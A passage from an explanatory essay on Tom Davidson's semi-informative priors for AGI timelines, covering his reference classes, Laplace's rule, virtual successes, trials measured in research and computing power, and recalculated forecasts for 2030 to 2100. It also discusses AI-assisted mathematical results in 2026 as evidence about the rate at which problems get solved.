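- Half-life of 117 years: 0.59 percent, or about 1 in 170

Tom Davidson used 1 in 170, which is the better figure because it matches the fitted curve. Over ten years the two rates give chances of 6.7 and 5.8 percent, and biases in the sample could easily matter more than that difference. Reading a half-life of 117 years as a yearly chance of 1 in 117 would be a larger mistake, because the average wait on the fitted curve is about 169 years. The average is longer than the half-life because some conjectures stay open for centuries.

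### Davidson's four classes

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) uses conjectures as one of four reference classes for AGI. From each class, he derives a first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of serious AI research would produce AGI, as judged before anyone had failed. He usually counts research years from 1956. His definition of AGI also requires that the system cost no more than a person doing the same work.

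In Davidson's model, the yearly chance of success falls with each failed year, by a formula that the next section explains. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 therefore gives a 50 percent chance of success within 100 years, whereas a constant yearly chance of 1 in 100 would give 63 percent. The conjecture figure of 1 in 170 gives an even chance after about 117 years if it is a constant yearly rate, but after about 170 years if it is the starting chance in Davidson's model.

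| Class | Data | First-trial probability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build | 11 successes, median 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000, with estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50 | The list has no failures |
| Transformative technologies that people were trying to build in 2020 | 10 technologies, with fewer than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1 in 100 | The expected number of successes is a guess |
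| Technologies that transformed work and society | 2 past cases | Below 1 in 130 | There are almost no cases |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The AI Impacts list | About 1 in 170 | Proving a theorem may be unlike building AGI |

Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures have the best data. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300 or perhaps higher. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from his individual figures by a factor of three or more.

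In Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the same work, Davidson says he tried to include some reference classes that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones. This sensibly guards against picking only convenient comparisons, but it also means that the middle of his range partly reflects how he chose the classes. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among classes chosen without regard to the probabilities they suggest.

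### The 11 successes

Davidson's supplementary document, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, describes the successes in ten entries, one of which gives two end points for research on DNA. He probably counted these end points separately, since doing so makes 11 cases and reproduces his median of 75 years and mean of 78.

| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1930: physicists don't know about the strong nuclear force | 1945: atomic bomb | 15 |
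| 1927: nobody knows that DNA carries genetic information | 1957: biologists understand how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
| 1900: treatments for infection rely mostly on folklore | 1962: most of today's classes of antibiotics are on the market | 62 |
| 1900: no controlled, powered aeroplane flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: more than 3 billion people use the internet | 70 |
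| 1895: physicists don't know about electrons or the atomic nucleus | 1970: standard model of particle physics | 75 |
| 1880: electrification begins in the US and Britain | 1960: electrification is complete | 80 |
| 1789: leading chemists doubt Lavoisier's account of the elements | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1927: nobody knows that DNA carries genetic information | 2020: scientists can read, make and edit DNA quickly | 93 |
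| 1881: first solar panel | 2017: solar panels supply 2.6 percent of the world's electricity | 136 |
| 1712: first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam engines supply 80 percent of US power | 148 |

Several of these cases don't fit the description of the class. Physicists in 1895 weren't trying to complete the standard model, since they hadn't yet discovered most of what it describes. The durations also depend on the choice of end point. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, three years after the starting date, but the table counts 69 years because it uses the Moon landing as the end point. For solar power, the end point is a 2.6 percent share of the electricity supply, which is an arbitrary threshold for success.

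Four of the cases measure widespread use: the internet, electrification, solar power and steam. Their median wait is 108 years, compared with 69 for the other seven, which are discoveries and inventions. A forecast of when AGI will first exist should therefore give more weight to those seven. The four slower cases are more relevant to forecasting transformative AI, although their long waits include the time people needed to build factories, power lines and railways.

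### How failed fields change the estimate

Everything on the list succeeded, and Davidson acknowledges that he picked the cases for that reason. Six of the 11 successes, or 55 percent, took 75 years or less. To see how much the selection could matter, suppose that for each success, another field has been trying for 100 years without succeeding. Those six would then be only 27 percent of the 22 fields, and the median wait, estimated with a Kaplan–Meier curve, would rise from 75 years to 136.

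Davidson's model gives a 55 percent chance within 75 years if the first-trial probability is about 1 in 60, and a 27 percent chance if it is about 1 in 200. One long-running failure per success therefore lowers the first-trial probability by a factor of roughly three. Davidson's own correction for this bias was the same size, though he chose it by judgement. If there were four such failures for every success, the right factor would be about ten.

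Failures are difficult to collect because researchers who decide that a goal is hopeless often move on without announcing it. Recording an abandoned field as unsolved up to the day work stopped, as with problem B above, assumes that it had the same prospects as fields where work continued. People usually abandon the less promising fields, so the estimated wait would still be too short.

Davidson replies that he counts only years in which a serious research field makes a sustained effort. People rarely keep funding an effort that is making no progress, so the decades of continued AI research suggest that AI is more like the fields that succeeded. Most experts also regard AGI as feasible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. These are fair reasons not to treat AI as a typical failed field. They are weaker evidence about timing, because researchers have also worked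 on fusion since the 1950s and most of them think a power plant is feasible.

Davidson's conservative estimate of 1 in 300 allows for other differences too. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, and it may need thousands of specialised systems that take more than a century to complete. Fields that announce a goal in advance may also succeed less often than people who explore freely. The estimate gives a 25 percent chance of AGI within the first 100 years of trying. His lower limit of 1 in 3,000 gives only about 3 percent, which he thought too pessimistic for a serious field with a feasible goal.

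### Two checks on the estimate

The other two classes mainly limit how high the starting chance can go. Davidson observed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society. If his method gave each of them a high chance, it would predict many such transformations. He expected fewer than half a success among them in ten years, or less than 1 in 200 per technology per year. The starting chance can be higher because the yearly chance falls as failures accumulate in his model, and he put the limit at 1 in 100. For readers who expected fewer than a quarter of a success, he suggested a limit of 1 in 300.

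It makes sense to test a method on other technologies before trusting it on AGI. But someone who already believes AGI will arrive by 2030 won't accept Davidson's guess about the decade, so the limit can't settle the disagreement. Even if the right expected number of successes is 0.5, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. Davidson put very little weight on the exact numbers.

Davidson's remaining class is technologies with effects as large as AGI's would be. Such technologies are certainly rare, and a common objection to AGI is that effects so large are unrealistic. Davidson assumed that there had been two. If they were farming and industry, the simple rate is two in about 10,000 years, or 1 in 5,000 a year. He instead assumed that the chance in each year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Recent years contain far more progress than ancient ones, so the rate rises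 to 1 in 130 a year. The chance of AGI should be lower than this, since the next transformative technology might be something else.

So a single assumption about technological progress raises the estimate almost fortyfold. The assumption is reasonable because an inventor in 2020 could draw on far more knowledge than a farmer in 5000 BC, but two cases can't confirm it. Davidson also acknowledged that no development may have had an impact comparable to AGI's.

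### Whether the yearly chance stays constant

A half-life describes a class well only if the yearly chance stays about the same. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an essay on Davidson's model, objected that it makes no sense to assign a probability to a "first trial" of AGI, or to assume that the first trial is related to later ones. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that the trials needn't be real. They are a way to produce a spread of possible waiting times, and a forecaster can judge whether that spread is reasonable.

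The chance of solving a problem in a given year can change in two ways. One is that the easy problems get solved first. Imagine that half the conjectures in a collection each have a 5 percent chance of being solved in any year, and the other half have a 0.2 percent chance. The average is 2.6 percent in the first year. After 50 years, almost all the easy ones have been solved, and the average for the remaining conjectures is about 0.6 percent, although none of them has become harder.

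The chance can also rise as methods improve or more people join the work. In the AI Impacts data, increases and decreases in the chance may have roughly cancelled out over the centuries, which would explain why a constant rate fits so well. But if a new method makes many problems easier at once, the old rate will be too low from then on.

### Problems that AI settled in 2026

AI systems helped settle several long-open mathematical problems in 2026. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best known is the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which calculate new coordinates from old ones using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

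In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, published a three-dimensional counterexample he had found with Claude. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three points to the same place, so it has no inverse. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, someone had checked it in Lean by the next morning. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have also verified it.

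*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the counterexample again in Isabelle, a different proof-checking program, and shows that the conjecture is false in every dimension above three. The two-dimensional case remains open, so a careful researcher would record one problem solved after 87 years and one censored observation.

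The Erdős problems give a broader sample. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind thousands of questions, some famous and many obscure. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. By early August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The table shows how far people had checked the article's AI results.

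| Problem | Claimed result | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 333 | Proof, December 2025 | Not new, because Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper |
| Erdős 728 | Solution, January 2026 | An AI tool called Aristotle certified the logic, and nobody found an earlier solution |
| Erdős 1196 | Solution, May 2026 | Terence Tao and other established mathematicians are among the authors of the paper |
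| Unit distance problem, from 1946 | Counterexample, May 2026 | Nine leading mathematicians commented on its correctness and presented a simpler version |
| Three further Erdős problems | Solutions that OpenAI announced in August 2026 | Quanta Magazine describes no outside checks |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's conjecture about the answer, but an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation. Soon afterwards, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. Forecasters shouldn't count these as two independent successes, because the first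 solution made the second easier to find.

### Measuring the change

A Kaplan–Meier curve would barely show what happened in 2026. The unit distance problem had been open for 80 years, the Jacobian conjecture for 87 and the Riemann hypothesis for 167. These waits are ordinary for a class of problems with a half-life of 117 years. The curve groups problems by age, so when a change affects old and new problems in the same calendar year, its effect is spread along the whole curve.

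To see such a change, a forecaster has to count the problems solved in each calendar year. Suppose she follows 100 open conjectures, and mathematicians settle six in ten years, which is close to the historical rate. In the 11th year they settle four of the remaining 94. The rate for that year is about 1 in 24, but the yearly average over all 11 years is about 1 in 106, which matches neither the first ten years nor the 11th.

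Three famous results are not enough to show that conjectures are being solved at a higher rate. If each conjecture has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, someone following 100 of them would see three or more solved in about 2 percent of years. Someone following 300 would see this in about a quarter of years. Nobody had agreed beforehand on how many conjectures to follow, and people noticed these three because they had been solved.

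The Erdős collection provides a list of problems, but its website has marked some solved problems as open. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind examined 700 problems marked as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Some waiting times calculated from the website would therefore have been too long.

In May another DeepMind team reported that its AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. At the historical rate for conjectures, about 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would settle about two of the 353 in a year. But the rate for Erdős problems was already much higher. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's list changed from open to solved, or about 67 a year from a list of fewer than 1,000. Some of these were also old solutions. Still, the gap is so large that much of it probably comes from the problems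 themselves. Many were obscure, and Bloom's website had just brought them to people's attention.

Language models have also done best in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, the fields to which most Erdős problems belong. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open problems, and that the remaining Millennium Prize problems were still out of reach. The Riemann proof came three months later, which is a good reason not to treat even an accurate list of what AI can't yet solve as a forecast.

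### Using a rate from unaided human work

The rate of 1 in 170 describes conjectures that people worked on almost entirely without AI. It was already a loose comparison for AGI, because a conjecture is one precise statement and AGI may need many separate advances. Since 2026 it has also been doubtful as a forecast for mathematics, because calendar years are a worse measure of effort than they were when a few specialists worked on each problem. A company can now use an AI system to work on hundreds of problems at once.

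AI research may not speed up as much as mathematics, because its results are harder to check. Lean can check a finished proof within hours, so an AI system can make thousands of bad attempts without losing much time. Researchers may need weeks of computing to find out whether a new training method works, and no program can certify a system as AGI. A forecaster who replaced 1 in 170 with the success rate of the best AI mathematics project would be using a more recent but less relevant reference class.

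A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. She does this if she raises the historical rate because AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, and later moves her forecast earlier because current systems are good at mathematics. It is safer to keep the historical rate as an estimate of how long hard problems take people working without AI, and to account for what AI systems can now do in a separate step.

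## Calculating a probability by year

Waiting times for comparable problems suggest how likely researchers were to build AGI in the first year they tried. A forecaster in December 2026 needs the probability that it will arrive by 2030, 2036 or 2050, given that 70 years of attempts have failed. Those failures should lower her estimate, and a short formula shows by how much.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. If she knows of only three days, she can hardly be certain about the fourth. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day and that, before the first day, all values from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely. After n sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the share of days with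 a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

The record for AGI contains only failures, one a year, for a total of 64 between the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and the end of 2020. Adding the two imaginary observations gives one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If AGI did not arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance that AGI does not arrive in any of the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 65/81, or about 80 percent, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20 percent.

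Davidson begins with this calculation and then rejects it. Before any failures, Laplace's rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. That is more optimistic than even Herbert Simon, who allowed 20 years. The rule leaves out the fact, well known in 1956, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Because the estimate starts much too high, it is still too high after 64 failures.

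The early predictions also depend on the arbitrary choice of time unit. If each month is a trial, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 percent, and if each trial lasts two years, it falls to 83 percent. But the unit makes almost no difference to the forecast for 2036, which is 19.8 percent with yearly trials and 20.0 percent with monthly ones. The absurd chance that the same method gives to the first year is therefore a better reason to distrust the 20 percent than the choice of unit.

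### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's assumption of a fixed but unknown chance and lets the forecaster choose four inputs. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a probability held before looking at the main evidence, and this one is only semi-informative because it uses general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI systems work. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI.

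The most important input is the first-trial probability, written here as 1/N. Laplace's rule sets N at 2. Davidson used the reference classes in the previous section to choose a best guess of 300 for N and a range from 100 to 1,000. He set this input by asking how likely success is over a long period, such as the first century. This also removes the problem with units, because switching from years to months gives twelve times as many trials but a much smaller chance of success in each.

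Virtual successes are the imaginary successes in the record before the real trials begin. With one virtual success and N = 300, the forecaster starts as if she had seen 1 success and 299 failures. After 64 real failures, she has 1 success in 364 observations, so her estimate for the next trial is 1 in 364. She could instead start with half a virtual success and 149.5 virtual failures, which gives the same first-trial probability of 1/300. Because this imaginary record is shorter, the real failures have more influence. After 64 of them, her estimate is 0.5 in 214, or 1 in 428. In general, with v virtual successes and n real failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v).

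To choose v, Davidson asks which changes of mind look reasonable. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1 in 100 and then sees 50 years of failure:

- With 0.1 virtual successes, her estimate falls to 1 in 600.
- With 1 virtual success, it falls to 1 in 150.
- With 10 virtual successes, it falls to 1 in 105.

A fall to 1 in 600 is too large, because 50 failures in a row would happen about 60 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 1 percent. But with 10 virtual successes her estimate changes too little, since even 100 failures in a row, which would be somewhat surprising, would only lower it to 1 in 110. Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

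Davidson credits two reviewers of his report, the philosopher Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with connecting the number of virtual successes to the choice of reference class. If AGI clearly belonged to one class of similarly difficult problems, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and use many virtual successes. But AGI fits several classes that imply very different levels of difficulty, so a low number is more appropriate.

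The start date determines which years count as failures. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but he also tries 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. With N = 300, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to only 4.8 percent. One could also argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. But when Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, estimated from French income per person, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as only 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1 percent.

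His last input is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year (the simplest option) or a given increase in research or computing power.

### Deriving the formula

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next m trials after n failures takes four steps to work out:

- The next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + n), so it fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n).
- If it fails, the one after it fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1).
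- Multiplying m of these fractions and cancelling as before leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1), the chance that all m trials fail.
- Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success, **m/(N + n + m − 1)**.

For N = 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent, which matches Davidson's result. Setting N to 2 gives 16/81, or about 20 percent, which matches Laplace's.

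If N = 300, a forecaster who learned nothing from 64 years of failure would keep her yearly chance at 1/300 and give AGI a 5.2 percent probability of arriving by 2036. Learning from those failures should lower her forecast by only one percentage point. If N = 1,000, the failures make almost no difference, because someone who expected AGI to take about a thousand years isn't surprised when it fails to arrive in 64.

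This weakens a popular argument that AGI can't be close because researchers have failed for so long. Anyone who forecasts around a 1 percent chance of AGI by 2036 must have believed, before anyone tried, that it would take many centuries. The failures are better evidence against being very confident that AGI is near. With a start date of 1956 and one virtual success, the probability in 2020 of AGI by 2036 can't exceed 20 percent, however high the first-trial probability is.

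The years since 2020 add six more failures, assuming that AGI in Davidson's demanding sense has not arrived. The table applies the formula from the end of 2026, with n = 70.

| First-trial probability | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 5.3% | 12.3% | 25% | 51% | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 2.3% | 5.6% | 12% | 30% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 17% | 2395 |

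For N = 300, the chance by 2036 has fallen from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of 16. If the forecaster again looks 16 years ahead, to 2042, she gets 16/385, which still rounds to 4.2 percent because six failures are very little new evidence about a problem she already expected to take centuries.

### A date that keeps moving away

The median remaining wait is the number of trials that gives an even chance of success. Setting the formula equal to one half gives m = N + n − 1, so the median wait grows by one trial with every failure. For N = 300, it was 299 years in 1956, 363 years at the end of 2020 and 369 years at the end of 2026. Each failed year moves the median date two years later, because a year has passed and the remaining wait is a year longer.

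Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she initially put the daily chance of rain at 1 in 2, her median wait for rain has grown from 1 day to 11. If she initially put it at 1 in 50, the wait has grown from 49 days to 59. The increase is ten days in both cases, but only in the first does she have to change her view of the climate much.

Suppose someone in 1956 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 20 years, which corresponds to N = 21. In 1976, after 20 failures, her median forecast is another 40 years, or 2016. In 2016, it is another 80 years, or 2096. She has followed the same rule throughout and changed her forecast only because AGI had not arrived, so a receding date isn't enough to show that a forecaster is irrational.

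Under this rule, the wait should grow with each failed year. Someone who says "20 years" decade after decade is instead using a constant yearly chance of about 3.4 percent, as if she had infinitely many virtual successes and could learn nothing from failure. This might still be reasonable if progress offset each disappointment. The AI Impacts surveys are further from the rule, because the experts' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Counting failed years can't shorten the wait, so the experts must have relied on other evidence, such as what AI systems had learned to do.

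With Laplace's N = 2, the median wait is n + 1, which is close to the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Davidson warns against using this rule early on. A building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much more than another month, because we know how long buildings last. The rule becomes reasonable only after something has lasted far longer than anyone expected, when n is much larger than N, and AI research is far from that point if N = 300.

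In other situations, failure should bring the expected date closer. British voters know that a general election must take place by a certain date, so every week without one makes it more likely in each of the remaining weeks. Davidson says his model doesn't suit events with a known deadline. A forecaster who believes she knows a date by which AGI will almost certainly exist needs a different formula.

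### Counting research and computing power

If every calendar year is one trial, 1960 counts as much as 2025, although far more people were working on AI in 2025. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in total researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because nobody in 1956 knew even roughly how much research AGI would take. If he had counted each researcher-year as a trial, the rapid growth of the field would have concentrated most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, and he saw no justification for such a precise expectation.

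He sets the first-trial probability so that the two definitions agree for a typical field. Research in the United States grew by about 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014, so a year of growth at that rate can count as one ordinary year. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by about 11 percent a year for two decades, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 failures become 160, the 16 years to come become 40, and the formula gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent.

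The estimate rises even though there are more failures, because N stays at 300. Multiplying both the past and future trials by 2.5 makes the numerator 2.5 times as large but increases the denominator by only about a third. With the same growth rate, there are 175 failures by the end of 2026 and 25 more trials by 2036, so the chance by 2036 is 5 percent. The growth rate is uncertain, since the estimates in Davidson's sources ranged from 3 to 21 percent a year. In his calculation for 2020, these extremes gave probabilities of 3.2 and 11 percent.

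A trial can also be defined as a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run. This definition requires Davidson to set an exchange rate between research and computing power. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given image-recognition score by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that time. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power, which makes a 23 percent increase in computing power equal to one ordinary year.

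He assumed that the largest training run in 1956 cost one dollar. By 2020 computing had become about 100 billion times cheaper, and GPT-3, the largest model he considered, had cost about $4.6 million to train. On his exchange rate, this growth amounts to about 193 ordinary years of failure. For 2036 he assumed that prices would fall another hundredfold, and he tried two levels of spending on the largest run:

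- At $100 million, computing power grows about 2,200-fold, or 37 ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 7 percent.
- At $100 billion, it grows about 2.2 million-fold, or 69 ordinary years, and the chance is 12 to 13 percent.

Computing power seems to have grown faster than in either scenario. The lower scenario implies growth of about 1.6 times a year and the higher one about 2.5 times, but the review of Ajeya Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten put actual growth at about 3.6 times a year. If the largest training run has grown at that rate since GPT-3, it was about 2,200 times larger by the end of 2026. That would be at least as much growth in six years as the lower scenario allowed in 16. OpenAI's models are consistent with this, since GPT-5 in 2025 probably used less than 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, and five years of growth at 3.6 times a year would make it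 about 600 times as much.

Rapid growth in computing power also adds failed trials, equivalent to about 230 ordinary years by the end of 2026, so it does not necessarily make the chance of AGI by 2036 higher than Davidson thought. If spending still reaches $100 billion by 2036, computing power will grow another thousandfold, equivalent to 33 ordinary years. The chance is then 33/562, or about 6 percent, half of the earlier figure, because more than half of the expected growth has already happened without producing AGI. If computing power kept growing 3.6 times a year until 2036, the chance would be about 10 percent, but at Davidson's prices the largest training run would then cost more than $30 trillion.

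Under this definition, if training runs stopped growing, there would be no more trials and the chance of AGI would be zero, however much researchers improved their algorithms. That result is odd, so it is safer to use computing power together with the other definitions than on its own.

Davidson's central estimate for computing power was higher, at 15 percent, because he averaged in three calculations that use comparisons with biology. One gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs by the age of 30, which he put at about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3 had used about a third of that total, and at the growth rate above, the largest runs would have passed the full total in 2021. Another starts counting only when training runs exceed two weeks of a brain's computation, so it includes very few failures.

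The remaining calculation spreads 80 percent of the probability evenly over 20 tenfold increases in computation, from two weeks of a brain's activity up to an estimate for the whole of animal evolution. Each step starts with a 4 percent chance of success, and each failure raises the chance for the steps that remain. By 2020 almost three steps had failed, so each remaining step had about a 4.5 percent chance. The expected date moves closer here because the forecaster claims to know roughly where the search ends, which is a strong claim to base on a comparison with evolution.

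### Combining the estimates

For his final estimate, Davidson gave a weight to each definition of a trial and to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The table shows his main choices.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
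| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also relies mostly on start dates much later than 1956, which leave out many of the failures. Davidson considered both the low and high estimates quite extreme because each combines several choices that push in the same direction.

The weights have to change as failures accumulate. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to AGI being impossible and 80 percent to the calendar-year version with N = 300. If AGI is impossible, the 64 failures were certain. If it is possible, they had a probability of 299/363, or 82 percent. The weight on impossibility therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or 23 percent. Including impossibility lowers her chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.2 percent. With N = 10, the weight on impossibility would jump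 to 67 percent. Davidson thinks this change is too large and is a good reason to avoid such a high first-trial probability.

Forecasters who average several models can easily forget to update the models' weights as evidence comes in. In one of Davidson's examples, a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone who keeps both weights at 50 percent will give every press a 25 percent chance of a sound, which implies a 58 percent chance of hearing at least one in three presses. But the true chance can't exceed 50 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the button never makes a sound. Lowering the weight on the first possibility after each silent press gives the correct answer, 44 percent.

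The 8 percent was a forecast from the end of 2020, and several of the years it covered have passed. Davidson's central estimate fell to 4.6 percent on the assumption that AGI had not arrived by 2025. The recalculations above for the end of 2026 give 2.6 percent with calendar years, 5 percent with research and about 6 percent with computing power. Their simple average of 4.5 percent suggests that the faster growth of computing power has not raised his model's probability of AGI by 2036 very much. It doesn't independently confirm his estimate, because all three recalculations use his first-trial probability.

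### Trials that never took place

AI research since Dartmouth hasn't been a series of separate attempts at AGI, each with the same chance of success. Davidson discusses this objection at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser. He uses the trials only to produce a spread of waiting times, so a critic can examine that spread instead. With N = 300, there is a 25 percent chance that AGI takes less than 100 years, a 50 percent chance that it takes less than 300, and a 3 percent chance that it takes more than 10,000.

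Many other curves also give a 25 percent chance in the first century. Davidson thinks that any reasonable one would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, unless it made those particular years unusually likely or unlikely. He admits that his argument isn't conclusive and lists 11 other kinds of curve that he had not examined properly. Even a factor of two would be smaller than the uncertainty about N.

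A more obvious fault of the basic version is that it makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI. Researchers had to make many advances first, so the chance should have been close to zero in the early years and risen later. Davidson tested this by splitting AGI into parts, all of which researchers must complete.

Suppose AGI needs two independent breakthroughs. To keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25 percent, each breakthrough must have about a 50 percent chance in that time, which corresponds to N = 100. By 2020 each had a 39 percent chance of having happened, so the chance of both was 15.4 percent. By 2036 these figures rise to 45 and 20.0 percent. If researchers had not made both breakthroughs by 2020, the chance that they will have done so by 2036 is (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4 percent.

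Adding a second breakthrough therefore raises the forecast from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and with 100 parts it reaches 6.9 percent. The forecast rises even though a task with more parts ought to be harder, because Davidson had already allowed for the difficulty when he set the chance for the first century at 25 percent. The parts make early success less likely, so more of that 25 percent falls in later years. When the parts have to come one after another, the results are similar after about 50 years.

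These results assume that the forecaster doesn't know how many parts remain. If she is sure that three independent problems remain and that each has resisted 64 years of work, the chance of solving all of them by 2036 is only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), even with Laplace's generous estimate of 20 percent for each.

Such a low number depends heavily on the problems being independent. Davidson points out that if researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 problems, this calculation would still treat the last three as no easier than before. Advances in AI often help with several problems at once, as better language models did on the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. Anyone defending a very low forecast this way has to name the remaining problems and explain why progress on one wouldn't help with the others.

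### Inputs chosen by intuition

The most serious objection to the model is that its forecast depends mainly on N, and the evidence for N is weak. Davidson's range of 100 to 1,000 gives forecasts for 2036 that differ by a factor of six, before accounting for any disagreement about start dates or weights. He acknowledges that he set the weights by intuition.

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time between the idea of a technology and its realisation. For the last class, Davidson mentions computers, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Babbage described a programmable machine in 1837 and Turing published his theory of computation in 1936, about a century later. Flight took more than 2,000 years. If a century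 is typical, N is about 100 and the chance of AGI by 2036 is now 5.6 percent. If 2,000 years is typical, the chance is 0.5 percent. Davidson wasn't sure what a full analysis of these classes would imply, and the estimates from these two examples of the same class differ by a factor of more than ten.

Intuition is also a poor guide to small differences in the definition of AGI. AGI that must match any person at virtually every cognitive task is harder to build than AGI that can do most office work. But a forecaster who thinks about "ambitious technologies" in general may choose N = 300 for both. Davidson acknowledges this weakness in his method.

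He has a better answer to the complaint that the same method would give a respectable chance to almost anything, including the philosopher's stone. Alchemists began trying many centuries ago, hardly anyone is trying now, and there is good reason to think their goal was impossible. Each of these facts changes an input and lowers the result. Work on AGI began more recently, more people are pursuing it, and there is less reason to think it impossible. The method does depend on the forecaster applying these distinctions honestly, since an enthusiast could still choose a high first-trial probability for a hopeless project.

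The model's inputs are easy to confuse with its results. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability is 1/300, or 0.33 percent, but *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* gives it as 4 percent, which is his calendar-year result for 2036. Using 4 percent as the input would mean N = 25, which raises the 2020 forecast for 2036 from 4 to 15 percent. Anyone who publishes a forecast from this model should therefore state N, the start date and the number of virtual successes with it, so that readers can change any they disagree with and recalculate.

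## Combining the base rate with evidence about current AI

Davidson meant his model to supply a starting probability that forecasters could update with other evidence. At the end of 2026, it gives AGI a 2.6 percent chance of arriving within ten years if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and a 5.6 percent chance if it is 1/100. Neither figure accounts for anything AI systems have learned to do. A forecaster who thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is relevant evidence needs a way to decide how much it should change the probability.

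### Updating by odds

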